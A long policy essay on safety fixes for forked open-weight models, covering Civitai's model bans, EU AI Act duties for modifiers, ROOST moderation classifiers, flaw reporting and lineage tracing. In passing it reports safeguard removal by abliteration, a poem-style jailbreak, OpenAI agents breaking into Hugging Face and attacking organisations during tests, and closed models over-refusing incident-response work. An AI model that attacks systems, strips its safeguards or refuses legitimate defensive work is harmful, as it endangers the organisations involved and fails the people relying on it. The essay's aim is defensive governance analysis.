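Removing a model from one host can move it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced a ban on models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, payment processors had pressed for changes because they didn't want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. The processors had no authority over any repository, but Civitai complied because it needed them to take payments. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models after it changed the policy.

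Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users had already begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord, and they moved over 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted. Some users shared software that copied models in batches. The copies had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users looked them up on a separate website that linked to each model's new address.

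Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. It bans sexual content made without consent, but it had no explicit rule against models of real people. Most of the models depicted female celebrities, though a few had other plausible uses, such as satire of Vladimir Putin.

Hugging Face could easily have found the copies by searching for the hashes of the deleted models, all of which Wagner and Cetinic had recorded. 404 Media found the copies by entering the researchers' data into the archivists' website. If hosts shared lists of these hashes, they could block exact copies of models that Civitai had banned.

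The archivists were also much better at spreading models than anyone has been at spreading fixes. A few hundred volunteers with no authority and almost no budget moved thousands of models in a couple of months because they wanted to keep them. Most owners never replied to the conversion bot, even though it had Hugging Face's backing.

### The argument over removing them

Few of the critics in the press coverage argue for banning every altered model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, concedes that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he thinks handing out finished models to everybody is different and wants "some conversations" with Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, is more critical, arguing that the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks and that nobody controls such a model after its release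 (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*).

On the other side, Weidmann says that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He gives no figures for the second claim, and they would be hard to collect because people run these models privately. Security work is the most persuasive use, since people testing a company's defences have to imitate an attacker and ordinary models often refuse to help. Woodward accepts that unrestricted models are useful to people investigating vulnerabilities. But SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that while some security firms value the altered models for advanced testing, others prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

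After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company wanted to use AI to work out what had happened. CBS News reports that safeguards on advanced closed models blocked the work, apparently because they misclassified it as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. The incident is a good example of the harm over-refusal can do, but it is weaker support for hosting altered forks, because CBS News doesn't suggest that anyone had removed the safeguards from the models Hugging Face used.

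That same month, more than 70 companies signed a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Hugging Face all signed it, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but wanted targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier to develop.

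The letter doesn't settle what a host should do. Hugging Face could refuse to host a fork advertised for writing ransomware even if a government left open weights entirely legal. Removing such a fork would be a fair example of the targeted safeguards that the signatories, including Hugging Face, said they preferred.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how such alterations work, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like something between models that only the developer controls and models with nearly every limit removed. For a host, the closest option is to require access requests. Having to state a purpose and wait a day would be manageable for a security researcher but might put off a teenager with a grudge. But any approved user can upload the files again elsewhere, and the Civitai archive shows that people will do so in bulk. Access requests would slow the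 spread of an altered model more than contain it, but that still seems better than open downloads for models whose makers advertise attacks.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

The person who decides these questions may soon answer to a new owner. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the site will remain an open platform, that it will keep supporting open models "from every model builder", and that developers will be free to choose their own hardware and cloud providers.

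Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was mainly reassuring its competitors. He did not mention the content policy, its enforcement or altered models. His phrase "every model builder" very probably referred to companies such as Google and Alibaba, although taken literally it would include the person who uploaded the GLM-5.3 forks.

Huang does write that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation. That could be the most valuable part of the deal for forks. Testing each fork before and after a fix costs more than most owners will spend, and Nvidia has the computing power to do it for them. Hugging Face could then show refusal and over-refusal rates next to each model, and rank corrected forks higher when there is some evidence that the correction worked. Huang makes no specific commitment to this, and Nvidia earns money when people run models, whether or not the models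 refuse requests.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not complete. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. In early December, Nvidia still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports. Until it closes, Hugging Face's present managers decide what stays on the site.

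## What EU law requires of those who modify a model

When Civitai banned models of real people, its users could move them to Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, from any country and through any site, so changing hosts doesn't exempt them.

The Act puts the duties for such a model on its provider. Under the definitions in *Article 3* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, the provider is whoever develops a model, or pays somebody to develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name. A free upload counts as putting it on the market if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", a condition that may exclude many hobbyists.

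The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission, the EU's executive, addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The guidelines also treat whoever uploads a model, rather than the site that hosts it, as the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a developer's duties by storing the files.

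### The one-third threshold

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of widespread harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

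To judge whether a change is significant, the Commission looks mainly at the computing used to make it. The modifier normally becomes the provider if

operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original

Suppose Heron's developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 10²⁴. If the law firm's fine-tune used 10²⁰ operations, it falls below the threshold by a factor of 10,000. For a given model, computing rises roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. So if Heron learned from 6 trillion pieces of text, the firm's fine-tune used about 200 million. The firm would need about 2 trillion to become the provider, which is more text than any law firm has in its contracts.

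If the firm doesn't know how much computing went into Heron and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for one without. (Above 10²³ operations, the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.) For Heron, this threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², a thirtieth of the one based on its actual computing. The firm's fine-tune is still below it by a factor of more than 300.

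To decide whether a merged model has systemic risk, its maker should add up the computing used to train all the models in it. Somebody who averaged four separately trained models of Heron's size would reach 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold, without doing any training. Most merges combine forks of one base model, and the guidelines don't specify whether the base's training then counts once or several times. For a distilled model, however, the computing used to train the parent doesn't count, so R1's own training would have been irrelevant when DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's output.

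The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

### What this means for forks

Even if the law firm counted as a provider, it wouldn't have to make its model safer, test its refusals or apply Heron's correction. The provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission limits these duties to the modification when the provider is a modifier, so the firm would describe only its own changes and its contracts.

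If the original model has systemic risk, anyone who modifies it using more than a third of the computing used to train it takes on the full duties of a systemic-risk provider. These include notifying the Commission within two weeks, testing the model and reducing its risks. Most people who publish forks could not afford nearly that much computing.

The high threshold helps people who add safeguards. The RealSafe-R1 team and NICT's researchers used too little computing power for either to become a provider by publishing the result. If every safety fine-tune required legal paperwork, volunteers would probably make fewer of them.

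People who remove safeguards benefit in the same way. Undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, for example, took a negligible amount of computing compared with the original training. The Commission reasonably expects heavy retraining to change a model significantly, but light retraining can also greatly change what a model refuses to do.

The compute threshold can also miss large gains in ability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable while using well under a third of the original training compute.

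The Commission has some room to correct this without new legislation. It calls the one-third figure "indicative", and the underlying test includes whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk. Removing refusals from a model that could help with a biological weapon arguably meets that test, however little computing it takes. But the Commission's FAQ ties the exceptional circumstances to the one-third figure, so the uploader of such a fork could fairly complain that the Commission had told them the obligations did not apply.

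### The original developer's duties

Since most fork owners aren't providers, the Act affects forks mainly through the original developer. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep information up to date for companies that build the model into their own products, so that those companies understand its capabilities and limitations. A tendency to explain how to forge prescriptions is surely a limitation, so Heron's developer would have to add it to this information once it found out. That is close to a duty to announce faults, but the developer needn't contact the owners of forks or supply a fix.

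Many developers of open-weight models are exempt from even this. The exemption covers models released free of charge under an open-source licence, unless they have systemic risk. To qualify, developers must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, including the model's limitations. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

The Commission's guidelines also affect how an exempt developer can spread fixes. A licence can restrict dangerous uses but must otherwise leave people free to use the model, so a developer might lose the exemption by requiring users to run the latest version, in a term like the one Google dropped. Developers can check who downloads a model if they don't discriminate unfairly. The Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment, unless it serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain. So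 a developer could probably ask for an email address at download and use it only to send warnings and fixes. Heron's developer would then have a list of the people to tell, which Hugging Face's family tags don't provide.

Developers of systemic-risk models get no exemption and have further duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to someone's health and lasting disruptions of critical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't mention sending the corrective measures to people who run forks.

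These duties continue after release. The Commission counts a developer's own later versions as the same model if they come from the same original training run, so a corrected Heron isn't legally a new model. The Commission's guidelines also make those who heavily modify a model responsible for systemic risk, partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee what they will do. This suggests that the developer should foresee lighter changes, of which removing refusals is the most predictable.

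Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Code's safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. For released weights, the Code therefore concerns the original developer, and the owner of an ordinary fork has no safety commitments under it.

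### Recalling a file that people have copied

The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request, where necessary, that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

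Article 93 applies only to providers. The Commission could ask Heron's developer to withdraw Heron, but the same request wouldn't oblige the law firm to delete its fork or Hugging Face to take it down.

Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop anyone in the supply chain from supplying it. Recalling it means trying to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A car recall works because the owner can bring the car to a garage, but open-weight models have "no undo button", according to *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG.

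The definition covers measures "aiming" at a result, so a developer might satisfy a recall by making a serious attempt. It could write to every company it knows is using the model, ask hosts to search for exact copies by hash, and tell repackagers to stop converting the old version. It could also put corrected weights at the old address, where new users and existing adapters would load them.

Simply deleting the repository could be worse for forks, because people may turn to unofficial copies, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A regulator who wants safer forks would usually do better to press for a replacement, a patch and a notice than for deletion.

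Article 93 gives the Commission a way to do this for models with systemic risk. Before requesting a measure, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer could offer to publish an adapter like NICT's, test it on the most popular forks and maintain it for some years. If the Commission made that offer binding, the developer would have a duty to do so, though fork owners could still ignore the adapter.

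### Deployers who know about a fault

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants, come closest to requiring people to act on a fault. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor these systems. A deployer that has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority, and suspend use.

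Suppose an employer screens applicants with a fork of Heron, and Heron's developer announces that the model marks down people with foreign names. The employer now has reason to think its fork does the same. It would have to stop using the fork until it had dealt with the problem, most obviously by installing the correction. It could also switch to another model, or show by testing that its fork doesn't have the fault. It couldn't leave the request open, as most owners did with the conversion bot.

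The duty has limits. The forged prescriptions probably wouldn't trigger it, because nobody screening applicants as instructed would ask for one. It also applies only if the employer learns of the fault, and an exempt developer needn't keep businesses informed. But an open-source licence doesn't remove the deployer's duty. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) generally excludes open-source AI systems from the Act, but not high-risk ones.

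None of this is in force yet. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

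Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside testing and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The question about monitoring is awkward for developers of open-weight models, who can't observe what people do with downloaded copies.

The Commission at first declined to name the companies it had asked for information, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them, after both admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen,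 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The incidents that prompted his remark involved models that OpenAI and Anthropic run themselves, so a recall would work.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some of which came from Chinese companies. Arab 48 points out that a request doesn't imply a breach. None of these accounts mentions a request to the owner of a fork, which is unsurprising because few fork owners count as providers.

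Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including the original R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to a model throughout its life, so a developer who publishes a corrected version before then doesn't appear to lose the extra time. That is sensible, since developers might otherwise delay fixes to avoid new duties.

### Other ways to regulate modifications

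Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three approaches to the risks that modifiers create: regulating the modifiers, making original developers reduce the risks in advance, and relying on guidance and liability law.

Direct regulation would let an authority act against the person who removed a model's safeguards, without waiting for the original developer. Well-meaning modifiers would also know what they ought to do, and even a simple duty to register would help regulators learn who modifiers are. However, the authority would have many more people to supervise and would struggle to check thousands of small firms, some of which might give up or ignore the rules. Many modifiers also can't tell whether they have weakened a safeguard. The law firm has the weights but probably not the test prompts, so if it had to assess its fork, the assessment could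 cost more than making the fork did.

Regulating original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on work that some already do, such as testing how a model behaves after further training. But if a modifier then does something dangerous, the authority may have nobody to act against except a developer who had no part in it. A company could also exploit the gap by having a subsidiary do the risky training. Strict rules for developers might push them to forbid modification or to watch their customers closely. Williams and colleagues concede that many of the possible duties are impractical for open models, which is a serious weakness in regulating forks this way.

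Guidance needs no new law and can change quickly. Suggestions include clearer version labels, published tests for modified models, and warnings to modifiers whose changes seem to have increased risk. Each would make it easier for a fork's owner to adopt a fix. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, has also published voluntary guidance. But it is hard to persuade thousands of busy or absent owners to read guidance. Liability law applies to everyone, but it acts only after harm has happened, and a victim would have to prove that a modifier was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Courts also develop such rules slowly.

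Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and placing duties on original developers whenever governments regulate them. They would add duties for modifiers only if harm from modified models continued. In 2025 they found verifiable cases of such harm "surprisingly scarce". Thorn's evidence that offenders make abuse images with derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a strong example of this harm and suggests that governments needn't wait long for evidence.

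Their proposed rule for modifiers suits forks better than the one-third threshold does. It would apply only to modifications of a model that the law already regulates. It would cover anyone who knowingly and significantly alters the model's safeguards, or who has other reason to believe the change could create unacceptable risk. That person would have to register and then show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

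Under this rule, the maker of an abliterated fork of a regulated model would have duties even if the work took only an hour. The law firm would not, unless it had reason to suspect a problem. But the rule covers what modifiers change, so an owner could still leave an old fault in place. Preventing that would require a further duty, for instance to respond within a fixed time once the original developer had announced a critical fault and supplied a fix.

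### The US federal review

The US government has a voluntary safety review for advanced models but has disclosed little about it. MacCarthy (2026) writes in an opinion article, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that the review "apparently excludes" open-weight models. If so, it presumably doesn't cover their forks either.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to include open models and ban those that fail. The usual objection is that people abroad would download a banned model anyway. He replies that they would still need somewhere to get the weights or run them, and that US law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. He accepts that services outside the US are a real gap and hopes for cooperation with China.

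He is right that a ban would make dangerous models harder for ordinary users to find. It would do less about forks, because a review of the original model can't establish what thousands of later versions will do. Reviewers could at least measure how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards, and check whether the developer has a workable plan for getting a correction to the people who build on it.

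## Joint bodies for sharing safeguards and flaw reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it doesn't require anyone to warn the owners of forks. If Heron's developer discovers that a poem can get the model to explain how to forge prescriptions, the law firm finds out only if somebody tells it, and it then needs a remedy it can use. Since 2025 several non-profits, companies and research groups have tried to supply warnings or remedies for many models at once. They control their own files and membership rules, but almost nothing about other people's forks.

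### A classifier that works with any fork

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges whether text breaks a written policy. OpenAI had worked on the release for months with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that publishes free software for moderating online platforms. The classifier is a fork, because OpenAI made it by fine-tuning its two gpt-oss models, which have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights.

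OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the model differs from older classifiers. Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples, without giving it the policy that the labellers followed. To change what it blocks, they must collect new examples and retrain it. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input each time, along with the text to be judged, then reasons about whether the text breaks the policy and gives a verdict. A deployer can therefore change what it blocks by editing the policy.

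Suppose the law firm checks every request and reply this way, under a policy that forbids instructions for forging prescriptions. When the firm hears about the poems, it adds a sentence saying that the rule also covers verse. This doesn't change the fork's weights, so it would work even for a fork whose owner disappeared years ago. The firm should still check that the filter allows ordinary work, such as a pharmacy's supply contract.

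The law firm should also check that the classifier follows the new sentence. Ponak warns in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a model may score well on a safety benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the tester's rules, then fail when given different ones. Testing a few dozen poems would be enough to reveal a gross failure.

OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which can also be slow and expensive to run. For some of its own recent launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total computing on this kind of safety reasoning. It uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the slower check. Even the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard is twenty times the size of a fork with a billion weights that it would be checking.

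A deployer can also leave the classifier out, as with any filter outside the model. OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all" to use the classifier's verdicts.

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises the release as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", which means that faults in the classifier can persist too. If someone finds wording that reliably fools it, every downloaded copy remains vulnerable until its user replaces it. Replacing a classifier is easier than replacing a base model, because most deployers won't have trained anything on top of the classifier.

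### Who decides at ROOST

ROOST launched its Model Community on the same day as the classifier. Anyone can join, attend fortnightly office hours, report a problem or contribute a document. OpenAI still controls gpt-oss-safeguard's weights. On its model page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI commits to using the community's feedback in future releases, but it chooses which suggestions to adopt.

ROOST has the final say over what goes into its own repositories. According to its governance page, its board appoints a Technical Design Committee of people with industry experience, who guide its software together with each project's maintainers. The licences let anyone copy a project and continue it elsewhere, which ROOST describes as a real check on its control. ROOST's *Open by Design* adds that people who contribute consistently also gain influence over a project.

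ROOST can set conditions for companies that want their models to join as official partners, but it can't make deployers install anything. According to its community page, a model must be free to obtain, run on any platform and be fine-tuned specifically for moderation. Partners also commit to licences that don't restrict commercial use or what people do with the output, since platforms sometimes have to report illegal material to the authorities. In return, ROOST promotes the model, helps with documentation and passes on feedback.

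### Policies and models contributed by 2026

ROOST's closest thing to a fix that fork owners can share is the policy pack, a written policy that others can load into a classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (24 March 2026) announced a set covering six subjects, including dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay and age-restricted goods. Two child-focused organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on the set, and everyone.ai then wrote its own policy on chatbots that encourage young people to over-rely on them. By May, the ROOST collection also included a Christchurch Call Foundation policy on terrorist and violent extremist content.

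A fork's owner can read a policy pack before adopting it, as a programmer can read a bug fix. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt its policies, but an adapted policy is itself a fork, so if OpenAI later improves the original, someone has to copy the improvement over by hand. Packs also differ in structure, so ROOST advises checking that a pack suits the classifier before using it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its published teen policies don't include everything in its internal ones. A Hugging Face community article, *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), had already welcomed gpt-oss-safeguard, but only as a beginning, because OpenAI had opened the tool while keeping its own policies private. A deployer who wants ChatGPT's protections would have to recreate many of the rules.

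Other companies have contributed classifiers that cost less to run. Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B, from May 2026, has 25 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion for each item, and it outputs a single yes or no. Mistral's Shieldstral, from that summer, has 3 billion weights and can run on one consumer graphics card. A deployer asks it a question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and it returns the probability that the answer is yes. In Mistral's own tests, it averaged an F1 of 84.9% on text, which is respectable for its size but still means many mistakes.

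The gaming company Roblox contributed three tools to the ROOST community, including one that checks speech in 30 languages. Mila, a research institute in Quebec, has a suicide-prevention classifier there, and ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) announced a wider partnership with Mila on protecting young people. The collection is growing, but deployers don't necessarily use free tools. Very few of the Hugging Face apps that AI Forensics reviewed appeared to check their output. This may be partly because open image classifiers are scarce, as Ponak notes, and Shieldstral arrived only recently.

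Hugging Face could do more about this than ROOST can, by requiring some of the apps it runs to use a ROOST classifier to stay online. It is a founding member of ROOST, according to ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action*.

### Reporting a flaw once

A deployer can edit a policy in a minute, but only if they know about the flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and a large group of co-authors, proposes a system for reporting flaws. Outsiders who find a flaw would describe it in a standard report. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and give legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

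A customer who finds the poem trick while using the law firm's fork may never have heard of Heron, so she would complain to the firm. The firm can't tell whether its own training caused the fault. A centre could run the same poems on Heron and a few of its other forks. If they all failed, it would write to Heron's developer, the repackagers who had converted the model and the owners of its forks. It could also suggest a sentence for their classifier policies, as a partial remedy until corrected weights were ready.

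Flaws in open-weight models would be hard to keep confidential. In software, researchers often keep a flaw secret until the developer has a patch and users have had time to install it. A notice to the owners of several thousand forks would soon leak, and many owners would never install a fix. Yet owners need some of the harmful prompts to test their models. A sensible compromise would be to announce the kind of fault publicly and let the centre run the prompts on an owner's model on request. That would also help small firms that have no test prompts or budget of their own.

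The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws since 1988, set a precedent for warning several companies at once in April 2025, when it published a note on jailbreaks that worked on their chatbots. Those companies ran the chatbots themselves, so each could change its own service. If it published a note about Heron, the centre would have to reach people whose names it didn't know and persuade each of them to act.

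CERT, the centre that Longpre and his co-authors propose, and the Partnership on AI all lack the power to compel a fork's owner to respond. The Partnership, a non-profit coalition, published guidance in 2024 that divides responsibility for open models among the original developers, the people who adapt them, hosts and application developers. Under this guidance, a firm that fine-tunes a model does have responsibilities, and the law firm would count as both an adapter of Heron and the developer of its own application.

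### What a flaw number would need to identify

Software companies already share a system for naming flaws, in which each flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and a public record that lists the affected product and versions. CVE-2025-32434, for example, is a flaw in PyTorch's loading function that was fixed in version 2.6. A company can run a program that compares these records with the software on its machines and warns staff about matches.

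This works well for the programs that load models. A record for Heron would be less useful to the law firm, whose fork has its own name and version numbers. The scanning program would have to follow the fork's family tag to find Heron's record, and would miss it if the firm had never added the tag.

A match also wouldn't show that the fork has the flaw, because the fork's own training may have reduced or worsened it. Heron might answer 40% of the poems and one of its forks only 3%. Someone would have to set a rate above which a model counts as affected, then test each fork.

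An advisory could name the faulty base model and the corrected release, give test results for the fifty most popular forks, and list the rest as untested. Owners of untested forks would know what to check, and a deployer choosing between two forks would have a reason to prefer one that had been tested.

### Finding the forks by comparing weights

Anyone who wants to warn the owners of Heron's forks must first know which models are forks of Heron. The declared links between base models and their forks are incomplete, and Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) that hosts have no way to verify them. The links matter for safety because forks inherit weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite research in which attack prompts developed on a base model worked better on its forks than prompts developed on unrelated models.

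When the link between a fork and its base is missing, comparing weights can supply it. A fork's weights usually differ only slightly from its base's, so they are much closer to the base's than to those of an unrelated model of the same shape. Han and Takahashi measured these distances for their Llama forks and found hints of the forks' origins.

Ogawa and colleagues recovered every parent-child pair in 25 small families by linking the models whose weights differed least. That comparison doesn't show which model in a pair is the parent, but an earlier method, MoTHer, infers this from the spread of the weights, particularly how many lie far from the average.

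Such comparisons are much easier for one family than for a whole site. Hugging Face had about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026, so checking every possible pair would take over 5 trillion comparisons. Heron's developer only needs to compare Heron with each repository, and can skip most of them because their weights have different shapes. An outsider would still have to download a lot of files. Hugging Face already has them, and could run the search and pass the developer's warning to the repository owners without disclosing their names.

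### Inferring ancestry from a model's answers

Some forks run only behind a company's programming interface, so outsiders can't compare the weights. Ogawa and colleagues designed a method for these, published in November 2026. It uses the probability that a model assigns to a given answer, which some interfaces reveal. (They call it TRACE-Edge, but it has no connection with the TRACE patch by Li and colleagues.)

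Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to the answers it was trained on, and a fork of that model should keep some of the increase. Suppose somebody trains the law firm's fork further, on translations. The invented figures below are average log-probabilities for the correct answers, so numbers closer to zero mean higher probabilities.

| Model | Contracts | Translations |
|---|---|---|
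| Heron | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Law firm's fork | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Translation fork | −1.2 | −1.5 |

To judge whether one model is another's parent, the method looks at the changes between them:

score = largest rise − the greater of the second-largest rise and the largest fall

Only the translation figure rises from the law firm's fork to the translation fork, by 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Both figures rise from Heron to the translation fork, by 0.8 and 0.5, so the score is 0.3. The law firm's fork is therefore the more likely parent. In the reverse direction, from the translation fork to the law firm's, one figure falls by 0.5 and neither rises, so the score is −0.5. A program calculates these scores for every ordered pair and picks the family tree with the highest total.

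Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on families of seven or nine models that they had built from Llama and Qwen. With the actual training examples, the method found the correct parent for 74.0% of the models, and a variant that needs a tuned threshold did so for 83.7%. With other examples of the same kind, those figures fell to 55.8% and 50.0%. Assuming that every model came straight from the base would have been right 31.7% of the time.

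The lower figure is the relevant one for someone tracing a safety flaw, because outsiders rarely have a fork's training data. The main method did worse than that in the families built on an 8-billion-weight Llama. Without the training examples, it found only 23.3% of the parents in those families, fewer than the 33.3% found by assuming that every model came straight from the base.

The method assumes that the investigator has every model in the family, including the intermediate ones. This will often be false on Hugging Face, since people delete models or keep them private. The investigator must also have a complete list of the tasks used in fine-tuning, and the main results assume that the investigator knows the base model. The method does not cover merged models.

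A missing intermediate model would matter less for a warning than for a licensing dispute. If the law firm never published its fork, the method might wrongly list the translation fork as Heron's direct child. The translation fork's owner should still get the warning about Heron. But nobody would know to tell the law firm, and nobody could trace a fault that began in the firm's own training.

### Testing one suspected fork

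*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method for the narrower problem of testing whether one model came from another. They designed the test for disputes in which somebody hides a stolen model's origin or falsely claims another person's model as their own.

The test uses the weights of both models and the weights that the parent had before its training began. From these, it builds an artificial third model:

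third model = parent's starting weights + parent − suspected fork

If one weight in Heron started at 0.10 and ended at 0.50, and the suspected fork has 0.60, the third model gets 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.60 = 0. This subtracts the fork's changes from Heron's starting point, and the third model is meant to capture the knowledge that fine-tuning altered or removed. Shang and colleagues give all three models the same test inputs and turn each model's responses into a list of numbers. If the suspect is a real fork, its list and the third model's should add up to roughly the parent's. Shang and colleagues accept the suspect as a fork if the match passes a chosen threshold.

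Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models, including when a thief has pruned the copy or retrained it several times. In their theory, a match is necessary for one model to descend from another, so a failed match is evidence against descent, but a match doesn't strictly prove it.

The test depends on a trusted authority that receives the evidence from the parent's owner and can obtain the suspect's weights, through a court if necessary. Anyone can download a public fork's weights, but usually only the parent's developer has the starting weights. Heron's developer could use the test to confirm a doubtful case before sending a warning. A volunteer mapping Heron's family would probably have to rely on simpler comparisons.

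### Alliances formed in 2026

On 27 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance. It promised that members would "remediate and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies", according to Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact after rogue OpenAI cyberattack*. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that the alliance includes 36 other companies and provides for sharing open models, data and defensive tools. Nvidia also released an open-source project to make AI behaviour easier to test, trace and audit.

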